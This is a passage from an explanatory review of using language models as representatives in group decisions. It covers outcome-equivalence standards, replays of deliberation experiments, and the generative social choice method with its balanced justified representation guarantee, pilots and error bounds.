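If the only purpose of voting is to select a result, A has lost nothing, since the tax would have passed anyway. But she may also care that the record shows her opposition, because a 3 to 0 vote suggests that nobody objects and could weaken her case for repeal. The formula can account for this if the designer counts the published tally as part of the outcome and gives it a payoff. The agent then fails under majority rule as well. The designer therefore has to judge what people are owed when deciding what the outcome includes, because the mathematics does not settle that question.

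If an agent gets a person a better result than they would have obtained themselves, that also counts as a difference under the standard. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Chen, Huang and Luo, 2025) models two people whose preferences are points on a line. Each agent's estimate of its person's preference is λθ + (1 − λ)μ, where θ is the person's true preference, μ is the model's default, and λ rises from 0 to 1 as the person reveals more. The group's decision is the average of the two agents' positions.

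In an example from Chen and colleagues, Alice wants a weekend activity that is 80 per cent introverted and Bob wants one that is 30 per cent introverted. If they averaged their real preferences, they would settle on 55. Suppose the default is 70 and λ is 0.5 for both, so that each agent asks for the midpoint between the default and its user's preference. Alice's agent then asks for 75 and Bob's for 50, and they settle on 62.5, which is closer to what Alice wants and further from what Bob wants. The researchers show that using agents never reduces the total preference loss, measured by squared distance, below that of direct participation, though one person may gain. Under outcome equivalence, the two agents have jointly failed both Alice and Bob, because the result differs from the 55 they would have reached themselves.

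### Replaying real discussions with agents

Jarrett and colleagues tested their account on the same British discussions that had supplied their training data. The 1,662 discussions involved 2,290 people in groups of three to five. A mediator drafted each group statement from the participants' opinions and revised it after their critiques. The mediator was a version of Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). Participants never saw one another's writing.

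The researchers replayed the discussions by keeping the question, the opinions and the first draft, replacing either one person's critique or everyone's with text from an agent, and having the mediator revise the draft again. They could then compare the new statement with the one based on real critiques. The agents were untuned and fine-tuned versions of the two smaller Chinchilla models, which have 1 billion and 30 billion parameters.

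Besides the person's opinion and the draft, each agent saw what that person had written about other questions in the session. In preliminary tests with the smaller model, this extra material helped most. Adding demographic details barely improved the results further, and demographic details alone worked much worse.

The payoffs came from a separate model trained to predict how much a given participant would agree with a statement. When untuned agents wrote the critiques, predicted agreement fell significantly among the people they replaced, whether they replaced one member of the group or all of them. With fine-tuned agents, it fell little or not at all.

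As a second measure, a much larger model, PaLM 2, judged the new statements against the original ones. When agents replaced only one person, they all scored about the same. Even the weakest, the untuned small model, came within 13 per cent of the original statement's score against itself. When agents replaced the whole group, that gap grew to 30 per cent, and the large fine-tuned model did notably better than the others.

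Jarrett and colleagues attribute the similar scores for single replacements to the mediator, which tended to ignore outlying critiques. For the participant who accepted a wealth tax but feared a severe one, the untuned small model wrote that it was unclear why the government wanted the change, then discussed £45 billion in revenue. A mediator that ignores such a critique produces much the same statement as before, so the agent appears competent, as in the tax vote example. The mediator would presumably also ignore an accurate critique from a person with unusual views, so the test can hardly distinguish a good agent from a bad one for that person.

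The predicted payoffs did reveal the untuned agents' failures, even when only one person was replaced. One reason to prefer the payoff measure is that a statement may look similar overall but lack the one clause that mattered to the missing person. But a Chinchilla model predicts the payoffs, and the agents and mediator come from the same model family, so shared tendencies could make the match look better than it is. Jarrett and colleagues accept that the strongest evidence of fidelity would be endorsement by the people represented, which they did not collect.

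The experiment is also narrower than the theory. The formula takes the worst case over a set of mechanisms and payoff functions, whereas the researchers used one mediator and one payoff model and averaged the results over many discussions. An average like this could hide the fact that a few people were badly represented. The agents wrote only the critiques, and they did so after reading what the person thought about the question. They therefore never had to work out someone's position on a new topic, which an agent must do when it takes part while its user is away.

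The researchers trained their agents on the first standard, by making people's actual words more probable, and evaluated them on the third. They suggest that future work could train directly for equivalent outcomes. If the mediator disregards outliers, this might make matters worse for people with unusual views, because a poor critique on their behalf would rarely change the outcome and so would rarely count as an error in training.

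Jarrett and colleagues meant their agents only for simulation, and they insist that real people must evaluate the results. The replay was possible only because real people had written the critiques that the agents replaced. Once agents take part in place of people, nobody knows what the group would have decided without them, so outcome equivalence cannot be checked without bringing some of the people back.

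### Later tests

Low and colleagues call this the closest earlier work to Habermolt, but they did not test their own agents against its definition. Their users were absent when the agents acted, so there were no real outcomes to compare against. Instead, they measured how similar the opinions within each discussion were, with 1 as the closest possible match. Opinions that agents wrote from stored notes averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the topic, though there were only 33 of those. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same phrase. This suggests that the model's tendencies were replacing users' views, but it does not show whether a different statement would have won if the users had taken part.

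Real ballots provide better evidence that fidelity depends on the voting mechanism. In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) had language models vote on behalf of real voters, using survey data about each one. The models ranged from GPT-3 to DeepSeek R1, all now well behind the best. In US presidential elections with two options, the agents' choices matched the voters' 84.5 per cent of the time. In the Swiss town of Aarau, where residents voted on how to spend a public budget across many projects, they matched only 5.7 per cent of the time for the actual vote and 28 per cent for a survey held beforehand.

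The agents in Aarau filled in hardly anyone's ballot correctly, but their collective results matched the real ones far better. How closely they matched depended on the rule for choosing projects. The match averaged about 70 per cent under two proportional rules, which give groups of voters influence over spending in line with their size. This was 31.6 per cent higher than under a rule that funds the most popular projects until the money runs out. Part of the advantage arises because proportional rules tend to fund a larger number of cheap projects, which makes overlap more likely. When Majumdar and colleagues held the number of winning projects equal for one of these rules, the match was still 22.8 per cent higher.

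Anthis and colleagues collected the human judgements that the UK experiment lacked. Each of 746 people took part in one budget discussion themselves and in another, on a different topic, through an agent that had interviewed them. The other group members were agents in both discussions. People rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they took part themselves and at 6.9 when an agent did. They generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately, and differences in how accurate they thought their agents were explained almost none of the gap in satisfaction. People may therefore want to take part for reasons that a more faithful agent would not address. Because each person's two discussions covered different topics, the study could not establish that an agent would produce the same outcome as the person it represented. The researchers also acknowledge that their simple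 task made changes in group outcomes hard to identify.

Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, objects to the whole approach. He includes Jarrett and colleagues among those whose simulations assume that agents reason roughly as citizens would, and he holds that simulated deliberation differs from real deliberation "not in fidelity but in kind". Across 1,320 discussions on topics from real citizens' assemblies, groups of five agents began with about a third of the diversity of opinion found among human participants. The humans' views converged during discussion, while the agents' views stayed about as far apart or drifted slightly further.

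Most of these agents had no information about any individual, so their uniformity is weak evidence about agents that work from a person's own writing. In a small follow-up, Flechtner gave agents value profiles drawn from real participants' survey answers, and the agents' starting diversity rose above the human level. But during discussion, people in the assemblies mainly came to agree more on policies, while the agents came to agree more only on the considerations.

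Under outcome equivalence, even these agents would count as faithful if their final decision happened to have the same payoffs as the real assembly's. That standard is too low for someone who values deliberation because people come to understand and answer one another's reasons. The objection is weaker against the UK experiment, where participants never read one another's words, so there was no discussion for the agents to reproduce.

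## Drafting proposals that represent a whole group

In the British discussions, a mediator wrote one statement for each group of three to five people. A hundred people with views on abortion are unlikely to agree on one text, and a fair summary would contain several statements that contradict one another. Fish and colleagues developed generative social choice, a method for writing such a list, called a slate, with a language model. They proved that if the model answers two kinds of question correctly, the slate represents every large enough group of people who agree.

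### What ordinary voting cannot do

In an ordinary vote, someone fixes the options in advance. Voters in the 2016 Brexit referendum could only keep Britain's existing relationship with the European Union or end it, even if an intermediate arrangement would have had more support. Participatory budgeting, as in the Swiss town of Aarau, offers more combinations, but only of projects that somebody has already proposed.

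Ballots also show preferences only about the options listed, so a ranking of three candidates doesn't show how voters would rank a fourth. This doesn't matter when the list is final, but anyone drafting a better option needs some idea of what voters would think of it.

A language model can help with both problems because it can write new statements and predict how people would rate them. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, describe this as removing social choice theory's restriction to a fixed list of options. Citizens' assemblies also write their own proposals, but Fish and colleagues point out that, unlike voting, assemblies can't include very large numbers of people and don't come with mathematical guarantees about the result.

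Mathematicians can prove much less about what a language model will write than about a voting rule, so Fish and colleagues divide the design of a process into two parts. They first treat the model as an oracle that always answers certain queries correctly, and prove what a process built on those answers guarantees. They then implement the queries with calls to a real model and measure how close its answers come to the oracle's. The proof doesn't depend on any particular model, so it still holds when a better one is used. But it assumes correct answers, so how much of the guarantee remains in practice depends on the size of the real model's errors.

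*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) called this the only method so far with verifiable guarantees of representation. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), Chooi, Gölz and colleagues have since proved a guarantee for choosing a single statement.

### The two queries

Let N be a set of n people and 𝒰 the set of all well-formed statements on the topic. As before, u_i(α) is the utility of statement α for person i.

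A discriminative query asks how highly one person would rate one statement:

DISC(i, α) = u_i(α)

A model that answers this query acts as the person's simulated delegate, because its answer takes the place of a rating the person never gave.

A generative query asks for the best statement for a group S of people, given a number r:

GEN(S, r) = the statement α in 𝒰 with the highest possible r-th highest rating among the members of S

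If several statements tie, the query may return any of them. The number r controls how widely the statement has to appeal. When r equals the size of the group, the query returns the statement whose lowest rating is as high as possible. When r is 1, the query can return a statement that one person loves even if everyone else strongly dislikes it.

Suppose seven of ten people hold view X and three hold view Y. Each person rates a statement of their own view 6, a statement of the other view 0, and a compromise, M, 3. If these are the only three statements, the r-th highest ratings are as follows.

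| r | X | Y | M | The query returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 | X or Y |
| 4 to 7 | 6 | 0 | 3 | X |
| 8 to 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 | M |

In their implementation, Fish and colleagues answer a discriminative query with one call to GPT-4o. The prompt contains the person's survey answers and their ratings of other statements. For generative queries, GPT-4o was poor at finding r people who might agree on something, so the researchers used a clustering algorithm to group people with similar views. The model then writes a statement for each of several groups, and discriminative queries identify the best statement. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that generative queries need many model calls, which is a drawback for a system that has to respond immediately.

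### What the slate has to guarantee

A slate W contains k statements and may include the same one more than once. Fish and colleagues require it to satisfy balanced justified representation, or BJR. It does so if there is a function ω that assigns each person to one statement, with n/k people per statement (rounded up or down), such that no group S, statement α and threshold θ meet all three of these conditions:

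- |S| ≥ n/k, so the group is large enough to deserve a statement.
- u_i(α) ≥ θ for everyone in S, so they all rate α at least θ.
- u_i(ω(i)) < θ for everyone in S, so they all rate their assigned statement below θ.

If n/k people would all rate some statement α at θ or better, at least one of them must receive a statement they rate at θ or better. α can be any statement in 𝒰, including one that nobody has written yet, so the guarantee is not limited to a fixed list of candidates.

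The equal group sizes prevent one side from filling most of the slate. An older requirement, justified representation, lets any number of people share a statement. With five places, it would accept one X and four Ys in the example above, because all seven X-holders could share the single X. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) gives a similar case with seven places, where two very popular opinions may be enough to satisfy the requirement, leaving the other five places unconstrained. BJR allows only two people per statement when ten people share five places, so a slate of one X and four Ys would leave five X-holders with a statement they rate 0, and they could object.

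If a group can object whenever all its members prefer some other statement, without a common threshold, there may be no acceptable slate. Suppose three people share one place. The first rates α 2 and γ 1, the second rates β 2 and α 1, and the third rates γ 2 and β 1; all their other ratings are 0. If they get α, the second and third prefer β. If they get β, the first and third prefer γ, and if they get γ, the first and second prefer α. Fish and colleagues combine two such trios, with separate sets of statements and three places between them. At least one trio then gets no more than one place, and two people are enough to claim another. With a common threshold, α is acceptable. The two people who prefer β rate it 2 and 1, so the highest threshold they can both reach is 1, which the second person's rating of α already meets.

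Because of the threshold, BJR also treats one person's 5 as equal to another's. Fish and colleagues note that the numbers assigned to labels such as "excellently" make almost no difference, since their process depends on the order of the ratings. It would still matter if some people gave top ratings freely and others never did.

### Building the slate step by step

Process 1, as Fish and colleagues call their main algorithm, builds the slate one statement at a time:

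1. Make a generative query about everyone who has no statement yet, with r set to n/k, and add the result to the slate.
2. Make a discriminative query for each of these people, and assign the statement to the n/k who rate it highest.
3. Set those people aside and repeat until the slate has k statements.

With ten people and two statements, n/k is 5. In the first round, the fifth-highest rating is 6 for X, 3 for M and 0 for Y, so X goes on the slate and five X-holders leave. Two X-holders and three Y-holders remain, so the fifth-highest rating is now the lowest. It is 0 for X and Y but 3 for M, so the final slate is {X, M}.

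This slate satisfies BJR. Two X-holders would prefer X to M, and three Y-holders would prefer Y to M, but neither group has the five members needed to object, and no statement is better than M for both groups. The Y-holders get a compromise they rate 3 and no statement of their own view. A comparison with other slates shows that BJR doesn't guarantee them even a statement they rate 3.

| Slate | X-holders' ratings | Y-holders' ratings | BJR |
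|---|---|---|---|
| {X, M} | five at 6, two at 3 | three at 3 | Yes |
| {X, Y} | five at 6, two at 0 | three at 6 | Yes |
| {X, X} | seven at 6 | three at 0 | Yes |
| {Y, M} | five at 3, two at 0 | three at 6 | No |
| {M, M} | seven at 3 | three at 3 | No |

Every slate that includes X passes, and every slate without it fails because all seven X-holders can object. The minority of three is too small to claim anything, and it gets M only because Process 1 selects the statement with the highest minimum rating in the last round. Elections with proportional representation have similar cut-offs. In *The New Mathematics of Democracy*, Flanigan and Volić (2026) describe the quota for the single transferable vote, in which voters rank candidates for several seats. With ten voters and two seats, the quota is four votes, so a group of three would fall short there too.

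With five statements, n/k is 2 and the minority is large enough. The process then runs as follows.

| Round | X-holders left | Y-holders left | Statement added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 3 | X |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | X |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | X |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | Y |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | M |

X and Y tie in each of the first three rounds, but the slate is {X, X, X, Y, M} however the ties are broken. One X-holder and one Y-holder are assigned M and would prefer a statement of their own view, but neither has a second person to object with them, so the slate satisfies BJR. Two members of the minority get Y, which they rate 6, and the third gets M, the compromise. Any slate of five that satisfies BJR must contain at least three Xs and one Y, so only one place can vary.

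The minority of three people in ten can therefore claim a place only if the slate has at least four statements. Fish and colleagues treat the number of statements as given, but suggest that organisers could produce slates of several sizes and keep the one that fits best. A longer slate is fairer to small groups but takes longer to read.

Hafid and colleagues object that a slate can satisfy BJR and still contain redundant opinions, which waste space when the slate has to be short. Their method looks for an opinion that differs more from the rest and could replace one on the slate without violating BJR. Fish and colleagues allow repetition because it may accurately reflect a group whose members all think the same. With real texts, the three Xs could be three statements of the same view, each giving different reasons for it.

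### Why the process works

The proof starts with any group of at least n/k people who all rate some statement α at θ or higher. Process 1 eventually assigns everyone a statement, so there is a first round in which one or more members of the group get one. Just before that round, the whole group is still unassigned, so at least n/k of the remaining people rate α at θ or higher.

The generative query could have returned α in that round. If it returned another statement, that statement's n/k-th highest rating must be at least as high as α's, so n/k people rate it θ or higher. The process assigns the statement to the people who rate it highest, and the first member of the group to leave is one of them. That person is therefore assigned a statement they rate at least θ, so the group has no valid objection. The same argument applies to every group, statement and threshold.

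If the queries are perfect, the process also needs few of them. It makes one generative query per statement and, in each round, one discriminative query for each person not yet assigned a statement. For 100 people and five statements, it makes 5 generative queries and at most 300 discriminative ones. The generative queries are harder, because the first one has to find the best of all possible statements for everyone at once.

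### When the group is too large for one prompt

A model can answer a generative query only about people whose views are in its prompt. GPT-4o accepts up to 128,000 tokens (word fragments), enough for about 250 people at 500 tokens each. Fish and colleagues also cite evidence that models may use very long prompts poorly. They therefore asked what a process could still guarantee if each generative query covered only part of the group.

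Their Proposition 3 shows that queries about too few people cannot guarantee this representation, however many queries the process makes. For n people and a slate of k statements, the limit is (n/k)(1 − 1/k) people per query, or 16 if 100 people share a slate of five. Suppose all 100 approve of one popular statement, but every set of up to 16 people also has a statement that only they approve of. For any such set, its own statement scores as well as the popular one, so the query may return it every time. Five of these statements satisfy at most 80 people. The remaining 20 or more all approve of the popular statement and are a large enough group to deserve a place on the slate, but the process never finds that statement.

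In principle, a process can guarantee BJR with queries that each cover n/k people, by trying every group of that size and comparing the results. With 100 people, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ groups of 20. Theorem 5 shows that no practical shortcut always works, even when each query covers an eighth of all participants. A process needs at least (2/k) · e^(n/12k) such queries to guarantee BJR. For a slate of ten statements, that is about 830 queries for 1,000 people and about 3 × 10³⁵ for 10,000.

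The proof hides popular statements among a huge number of unpopular ones. In one example, 1,000 people each belong to one of five secret teams of about 200, and each team has a statement that all its members approve of. Every set of 50 people also has a statement that only its members approve of. A query about 125 people includes about 25 from each team, so it returns a statement with 50 supporters instead of a team's statement. It would return a team's statement only if the 125 people included more than 50 members of that team, which is extremely unlikely. Without the team statements, a slate of ten satisfies at most 500 people. At least one team then has 100 or more unsatisfied members, enough to claim a place on the slate.

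Fish and colleagues consider these cases contrived because real opinions have some structure. It's implausible that every set of 50 people has a statement that appeals only to them. To measure this structure, they use the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension from machine learning theory. It is the size of the largest set of possible people in which every subset has a statement that all its members, and nobody else in the set, rate above some threshold.

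If opinions lie on a line from left to right and people prefer statements close to their own position, the VC dimension is 2. With two people, there can be statements that appeal to only one of them, to both or to neither. With three, any statement that appeals to the two outer people also appeals to the one in the middle. Fish and colleagues give a figure of 4 for opinions that vary in three ways, such as on social, economic and religious questions. Even if nothing is known about people's preferences, the dimension is at most about 1,000 for statements of 50 English words, because the number of such statements is limited.

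If the VC dimension is finite, the share of a large enough random sample that rates a statement above a threshold is close to the share of the whole population that does, for all statements and thresholds at once. In each round of Process 2, the algorithm draws a random sample of participants, drops those who already have a statement, and makes a generative query about the rest. It still makes a discriminative query for everyone who is waiting, but each of those prompts concerns only one person. To allow for sampling error, Process 2 with five statements looks for support from 19 per cent of the original sample, where Process 1 would need 20, and assigns each statement to only 18 per cent of the population. The last 10 per cent of people, who are too few to object, fill the places left under the five statements.

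Theorem 6 shows that this process satisfies BJR with probability at least 1 − δ, where the organisers choose the error rate δ. The sample size is 16 · C · k⁴ · (d + log(k/δ)), where d is the VC dimension and C is a fixed constant. The sample size doesn't depend on the number of participants, so Fish and colleagues conclude that the process could serve a national audience even though prompts have limited length.

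That conclusion is mathematically correct, but the required sample can be too large for an actual prompt. For five statements, a VC dimension of 4 and an error rate of one in a million, the formula gives a sample of about 194,000 people even if C is only 1, and the proof uses a larger value. At 500 tokens each, their answers would take up about 97 million tokens. Doubling the number of statements makes the sample at least 16 times larger. These bounds cover the worst case. A few hundred people may be enough in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

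### One statement per person

Under BJR, how well a person is represented depends on a single statement in the slate. One might object that people care about the whole slate, and that a large group should be able to claim several statements that all its members like. Other requirements in social choice theory, such as extended justified representation, take this approach by adding up each person's ratings of all the statements.

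Fish and colleagues matched each person to one statement because adding up a person's ratings across several statements favours bland ones. Suppose two people share a slate of two statements. Each has a specific statement that they rate 3 and the other person rates 0, and there are two vague statements that both people rate 2. The vague statements give each person a total of 4, compared with 3 for the specific ones, so extended justified representation rules out the specific slate. BJR requires the specific slate, because a person matched to a statement they rate 2 can object that they would have rated another one 3. A reader learns more about what people think from the specific statements.

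Under BJR, a large group can still claim several statements by dividing its members among them, as the X-holders did with three of five places, but it doesn't always get a proportional share. In another example from Fish and colleagues, six people share four statements. Three of them agree, so their proportional share is two statements, and the other three each hold a different view. BJR allows a slate with one statement for each of those other three and only one for the three who agree, even if just two of them like it. The third is then the only dissatisfied person, and an objection needs at least 1.5 people.

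Fish and colleagues returned to this objection in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), written with Niclas Boehmer. In this version, statements vary in length and share a word budget. BJR then implies a form of extended justified representation, provided that any two statements can be joined into one that is no longer than both together and that each person rates at least as highly as the sum of that person's ratings for the two. This condition is reasonable for requests to a city council, where a resident may want both a bus lane and a park. The reply is weaker for whole viewpoints on abortion, the kind of statement BJR was designed for, because a text that joins two opposing positions would contradict itself.

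### Who writes the options

Whoever decides what goes on a ballot can influence the result without voting, which political scientists call agenda control. In generative social choice, a language model writes the options and also predicts how people will rate them, so the same bias could affect both. Researchers working on Polis, a platform where people vote on one another's comments, warned of an "excessive concentration of interpretive power" when models summarise public opinion (cited in *Agora*, 2026).

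Proposals drafted by language models may misrepresent the group. Besides the liberal defaults that Fulay and colleagues found, *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) cites findings that language models reflect the views of older people poorly. Hafid and colleagues cite evidence that model-written summaries under-represent minority views. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia list the risk that a model generates too many or too few statements from a particular perspective.

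In the example with five places, suppose the model never writes Y. The process still adds three Xs, but then has nothing better than M for the remaining X-holder and the three Y-holders. The slate becomes {X, X, X, M, M}, and every Y-holder gets a compromise. This violates BJR, since three people would rate Y at 6, but the process can't detect the violation because its generative query never returns Y.

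For important decisions, Fish and colleagues propose to "trust, but verify". Participants would vote on one another's own statements alongside the model's slate, and the organisers would adopt the slate only if none of the participants' statements revealed a violation of BJR. If one did, the organisers could run the process again or choose a slate that satisfies BJR from the statements people had voted on. The result would be no worse than without a model, even if someone had tampered with the model's output.

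The check works if at least one Y-holder has written down Y. It also requires people to read and rate many statements, which is much of the work that simulated delegates were meant to save. Hafid and colleagues add that checking BJR exactly is impractical with very many participants. Organisers could first test the assignment the process has already produced by counting how many people prefer each alternative, which is easy. They would need the harder calculation only if that assignment failed.

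A model could also disadvantage the minority without violating BJR. Suppose there are two places and the model never writes M. Process 1 adds X, and then X and Y tie for the second place because the lowest rating for each is 0. If it adds X again, the Y-holders get a statement they rate 0 instead of one they rate 3. The slate {X, X} satisfies BJR, so even a vote by every participant would not reveal a violation. To catch this, organisers would also need another check, such as the lowest rating anyone gives their assigned statement.

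Organisers could avoid the problem by using only people's own words. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) applied justified representation to comments about campus protests on Remesh, a platform where people write answers and vote on each other's. Enforcing this requirement made the selected comments significantly more representative without reducing other measures of conversation quality. But a selection rule cannot choose the compromise M if nobody wrote it, so this approach brings back the limit on options that the model was supposed to remove.

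Lazar and Manuali would keep language models out of formal democratic decisions and use them to strengthen informal public debate. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia also say their method should at most inform political decisions, not automate them. A biased slate does less harm in a report to legislators, who can compare it with other evidence, than as the options in a binding vote.

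## What happens to the guarantee when the model errs

The proof behind Process 1 assumes that the model answers perfectly, which no real model does. Fish and colleagues measured GPT-4o's errors on their abortion survey and tested a finished slate on new people. In the 2025 follow-up, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia proved how much of the guarantee remains when the errors stay within known limits.

### Predicting one person's rating

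Each of the 100 people in the survey rated how well five sample statements captured their view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). The researchers withheld one rating at a time and had GPT-4o predict it from the person's written answers and other four ratings. Across the 500 predictions, the average error was 0.93 points.

Process 1 uses only the order of the ratings, so the researchers also checked how often GPT-4o got the order right. When two true ratings differed, the model ordered them correctly 86.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Most mistakes involved ratings one step apart.

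A model could score well on this test just by knowing which statements are popular, or which people give high ratings to everything. To rule this out, Fish and colleagues measured accuracy separately for different people's ratings of the same statement (83.3 per cent) and for one person's ratings of different statements (87.4 per cent). The lower figure matters more for assigning people to statements, because in each round Process 1 ranks people by their predicted ratings of one statement. GPT-4o gets about one in six comparisons of this kind wrong.

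The real task may be harder than the test, because the five sample statements took distinct positions, while the candidates for a slate may differ only in emphasis. GPT-4o also had four of the person's ratings, with written reasons for each, and many delegates would not have comparable information.

### Finding people who could agree

The generative query was harder to implement. The researchers first gave the model everyone's views in one prompt and asked for a statement that r of them would rate highly, but the statement changed too little with r. In an earlier version of the study using GPT-4, the output also varied with the wording of the prompt and the order of the people in it. Statements for large groups tended to be bland, probably because the model wrote them to suit everyone.

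GPT-4o still performed poorly when prompted to choose r people first and then write for them. Only the choice of people caused problems, so the researchers used the clustering algorithm for that step.

GPT-4o summarises each person's answers as bullet points. The program draws 50 of these points at random, and GPT-4o scores how well each one fits each person. This gives each person 50 scores, and the clustering algorithm groups people whose scores are similar.

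The researchers tested this approach in the GPT-4 version. In each of 50 trials, they drew 40 people at random and looked for the statement whose 20th-best rating was highest, as in the fourth round of Process 1 with 100 people and five statements. Statements written for six similar people did better overall than statements written for all 40, for five random people or for one random person. But they were the best of the four kinds in only about a third of the trials, so the researchers kept several methods and chose the best statement each time.

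No participant rated these statements, so the scores were predictions. Choosing the highest-scoring statement from many candidates also favours statements that the model overrates. No one can measure how far the winner falls short of the ideal, because that would require searching all possible statements.

### Testing a slate on new people

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues ran the whole process on the abortion survey. They had recruited participants through Prolific, a paid-survey website, and matched them to the US population by gender and 2020 presidential vote. They removed submissions that looked machine-written, including one containing "You've hit the Free plan limit for GPT-4o".

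Three of the five statements on the slate said that abortion should be legal and a woman's own decision. One said that it should be illegal in most cases. The last opposed abortion as a form of birth control but accepted it in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life. This roughly matched the survey, where about 60 people preferred one of the two pro-choice samples, 17 preferred a sample that allowed abortion only in certain circumstances, and 15 preferred a sample that called for a ban. About eight preferred to allow abortion in the first trimester and restrict it afterwards. No statement took that position, but eight people are too few for BJR to guarantee them one.

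For comparison, GPT-4o wrote another slate in a single call, with all the survey answers in the prompt. A new sample of 100 US residents rated the statements on both slates. For each slate, the researchers then assigned 20 people to every statement in the way that gave the highest average rating.

| Result among the 100 new people | Process 1 | Single call |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned statement captures their view "exceptionally" | 54 | 50 |
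| "Excellently" | 30 | 28 |
| Less than "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Average rating, from 0 to 6 | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| Largest group with a shared objection | 5 | 9 |

The single call did nearly as well, with 78 people in the top two categories against 84. With one sample of 100 people, that difference may be chance. The larger difference is in the last row, which counts people who would all rate the same statement from the other slate at a certain level and all rate their own below that level. The group of nine wanted one of Process 1's pro-choice statements. The single-call slate had only two statements supporting legal abortion without a time limit, although about 60 per cent of the original sample favoured that position.

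A BJR violation would need 20 people, so neither slate came close to failing. But BJR covers every possible statement, and the researchers could test each slate only against the five statements in the other slate. GPT-4o generated both slates, so any view missing from its output would also be missing from the test.

The raters were also not the people whose answers had produced the slate. The pilot therefore showed that a slate based on one sample can suit another sample of the same population. It did not test whether any delegate had correctly predicted its own person's reaction to the slate. The pilot matched people to statements after they had rated the statements. This was a fair way to judge the slate, because BJR only requires that a suitable assignment exists, but it hid another source of error. In actual use, Process 1 would assign people by predicted ratings and would put some of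 them with the wrong statement.

An earlier pilot, run in November 2023 with GPT-4, was about how far chatbots should adapt to their users. It was part of an OpenAI grant programme on democratic input to AI. The design was similar, with 100 people to generate the slate and 100 others to rate it. The five statements dealt mainly with privacy, user control and truthfulness. 75 raters said that a statement captured their opinion "perfectly" and 18 said "mostly". The rating scale was different, so the total of 93 can't be compared with the 84 in the abortion pilot.

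### A guarantee that allows for errors

In Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia's version, the slate has a word limit and each person controls an equal share of the words. The process starts at the highest rating and finds the statement that the most people would rate that highly. If those people's combined shares cover the statement's length, the process adds it to the slate and sets aside just enough of them to cover that length. It tries statements of various lengths, and when it can add no more, it lowers the required rating by one step.

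Four numbers limit how wrong the model can be:

- β is the largest possible gap between a predicted rating and the true one.
- γ is the smallest share of the best statement's support that the model's statement can have. If γ is 0.8, it has at least 80 per cent as many supporters.
- δ is how much lower a rating may be and still count as support for the model's statement.
- μ limits the comparison to shorter statements. If μ is 0.9 and the limit is 40 words, the model's statement only has to compete with statements of up to 36 words. The researchers added this number because GPT-4o often wrote less than it was allowed to.

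Perfect queries have β = δ = 0 and γ = μ = 1. With errors, the researchers relax BJR by two allowances, b and d. A group can object only if it is d times the usual size, and if everyone in it rates some statement at least θ but rates their assigned statement below θ − b. Theorem 3.2 shows that the process satisfies this weaker requirement with

b = 2β + δ and d = 1/(γμ).

The table applies the theorem to 100 people and five statements of equal length, where 20 people would normally be enough to object.

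| β | δ | γ | μ | Allowance in rating levels (b) | People needed to object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 28 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 3 | 28 |

In the last row, b is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3 and d is 1/0.72, or about 1.39, so a group has to be about 39 per cent larger than usual. If 28 people would all rate some statement 6, the theorem guarantees that at least one of them gets a statement they rate 3 or higher. With perfect queries, 20 people would be enough, and at least one of them would get a statement they rate 6. If a group's best statement would earn only a 3 from its members, the weaker guarantee gives them nothing, because no rating is more than three levels below 3.

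Prediction errors count twice because they can affect a person at two points. The 28 people would rate the ideal statement 6, but the model may write one they would rate 5 (an error of δ). The model may then predict their rating as 4 (an error of β), so the process does not add the statement until it has lowered the required rating to 4. At that level, the process may assign one of the 28 to a statement that the model predicts they would rate 4 but they would actually rate 3 (β again).

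The other two errors increase the number of people a group needs. If only 80 per cent of the group supports the model's statement, the group must be large enough that this 80 per cent meets the number required for a statement of that length. If the model finds a 36-word statement only when its limit is 40 words, the group needs as many people as a 40-word statement requires.

No other process can reduce the allowance in ratings, even if γ and μ are both 1. Suppose a person rates one statement 1 and another 1 + 2β. A model with error β may predict 1 + β for both, so its predictions don't show which one the person prefers. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia use this to construct a population in which one group deserves a statement, but the model's predictions for that group are the same as for everyone else. The process can then leave the whole group with statements they rate 1.

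The limit for group size is close but not exact. With w statements on the slate, d must be greater than (1/μ) · w/(wγ + 1). If γ is 0.8 and μ is 0.9, this bound is 1.11 for five statements and 1.31 for twenty, and it approaches 1.39 as the slate gets longer. When all statements count as the same length, a modified process closes the gap, but it requires the values of γ and μ. The main process doesn't require the values of any of the four errors, but organisers who have not measured them do not know how strong their guarantee is.

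### Average errors and worst-case errors

β has to bound the error for every person and every statement, so GPT-4o's average error of 0.93 is not an estimate of it. If the maximum were 1, nearly all 500 errors would have to be close to 1, which is implausible. If GPT-4o is wrong by 3 about one person and one statement, β is at least 3 and b is at least 6, so the theorem guarantees nothing on a scale from 0 to 6. Nobody can measure γ and δ directly either, since both depend on the best possible statement.

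Simulations give a better idea of what ordinary errors do. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia created artificial populations of 60 people with random positions on five issues. The possible statements were few enough for a computer to find the best one, so the researchers could add errors of a chosen size. They ran the process on 100 populations at each level of error.

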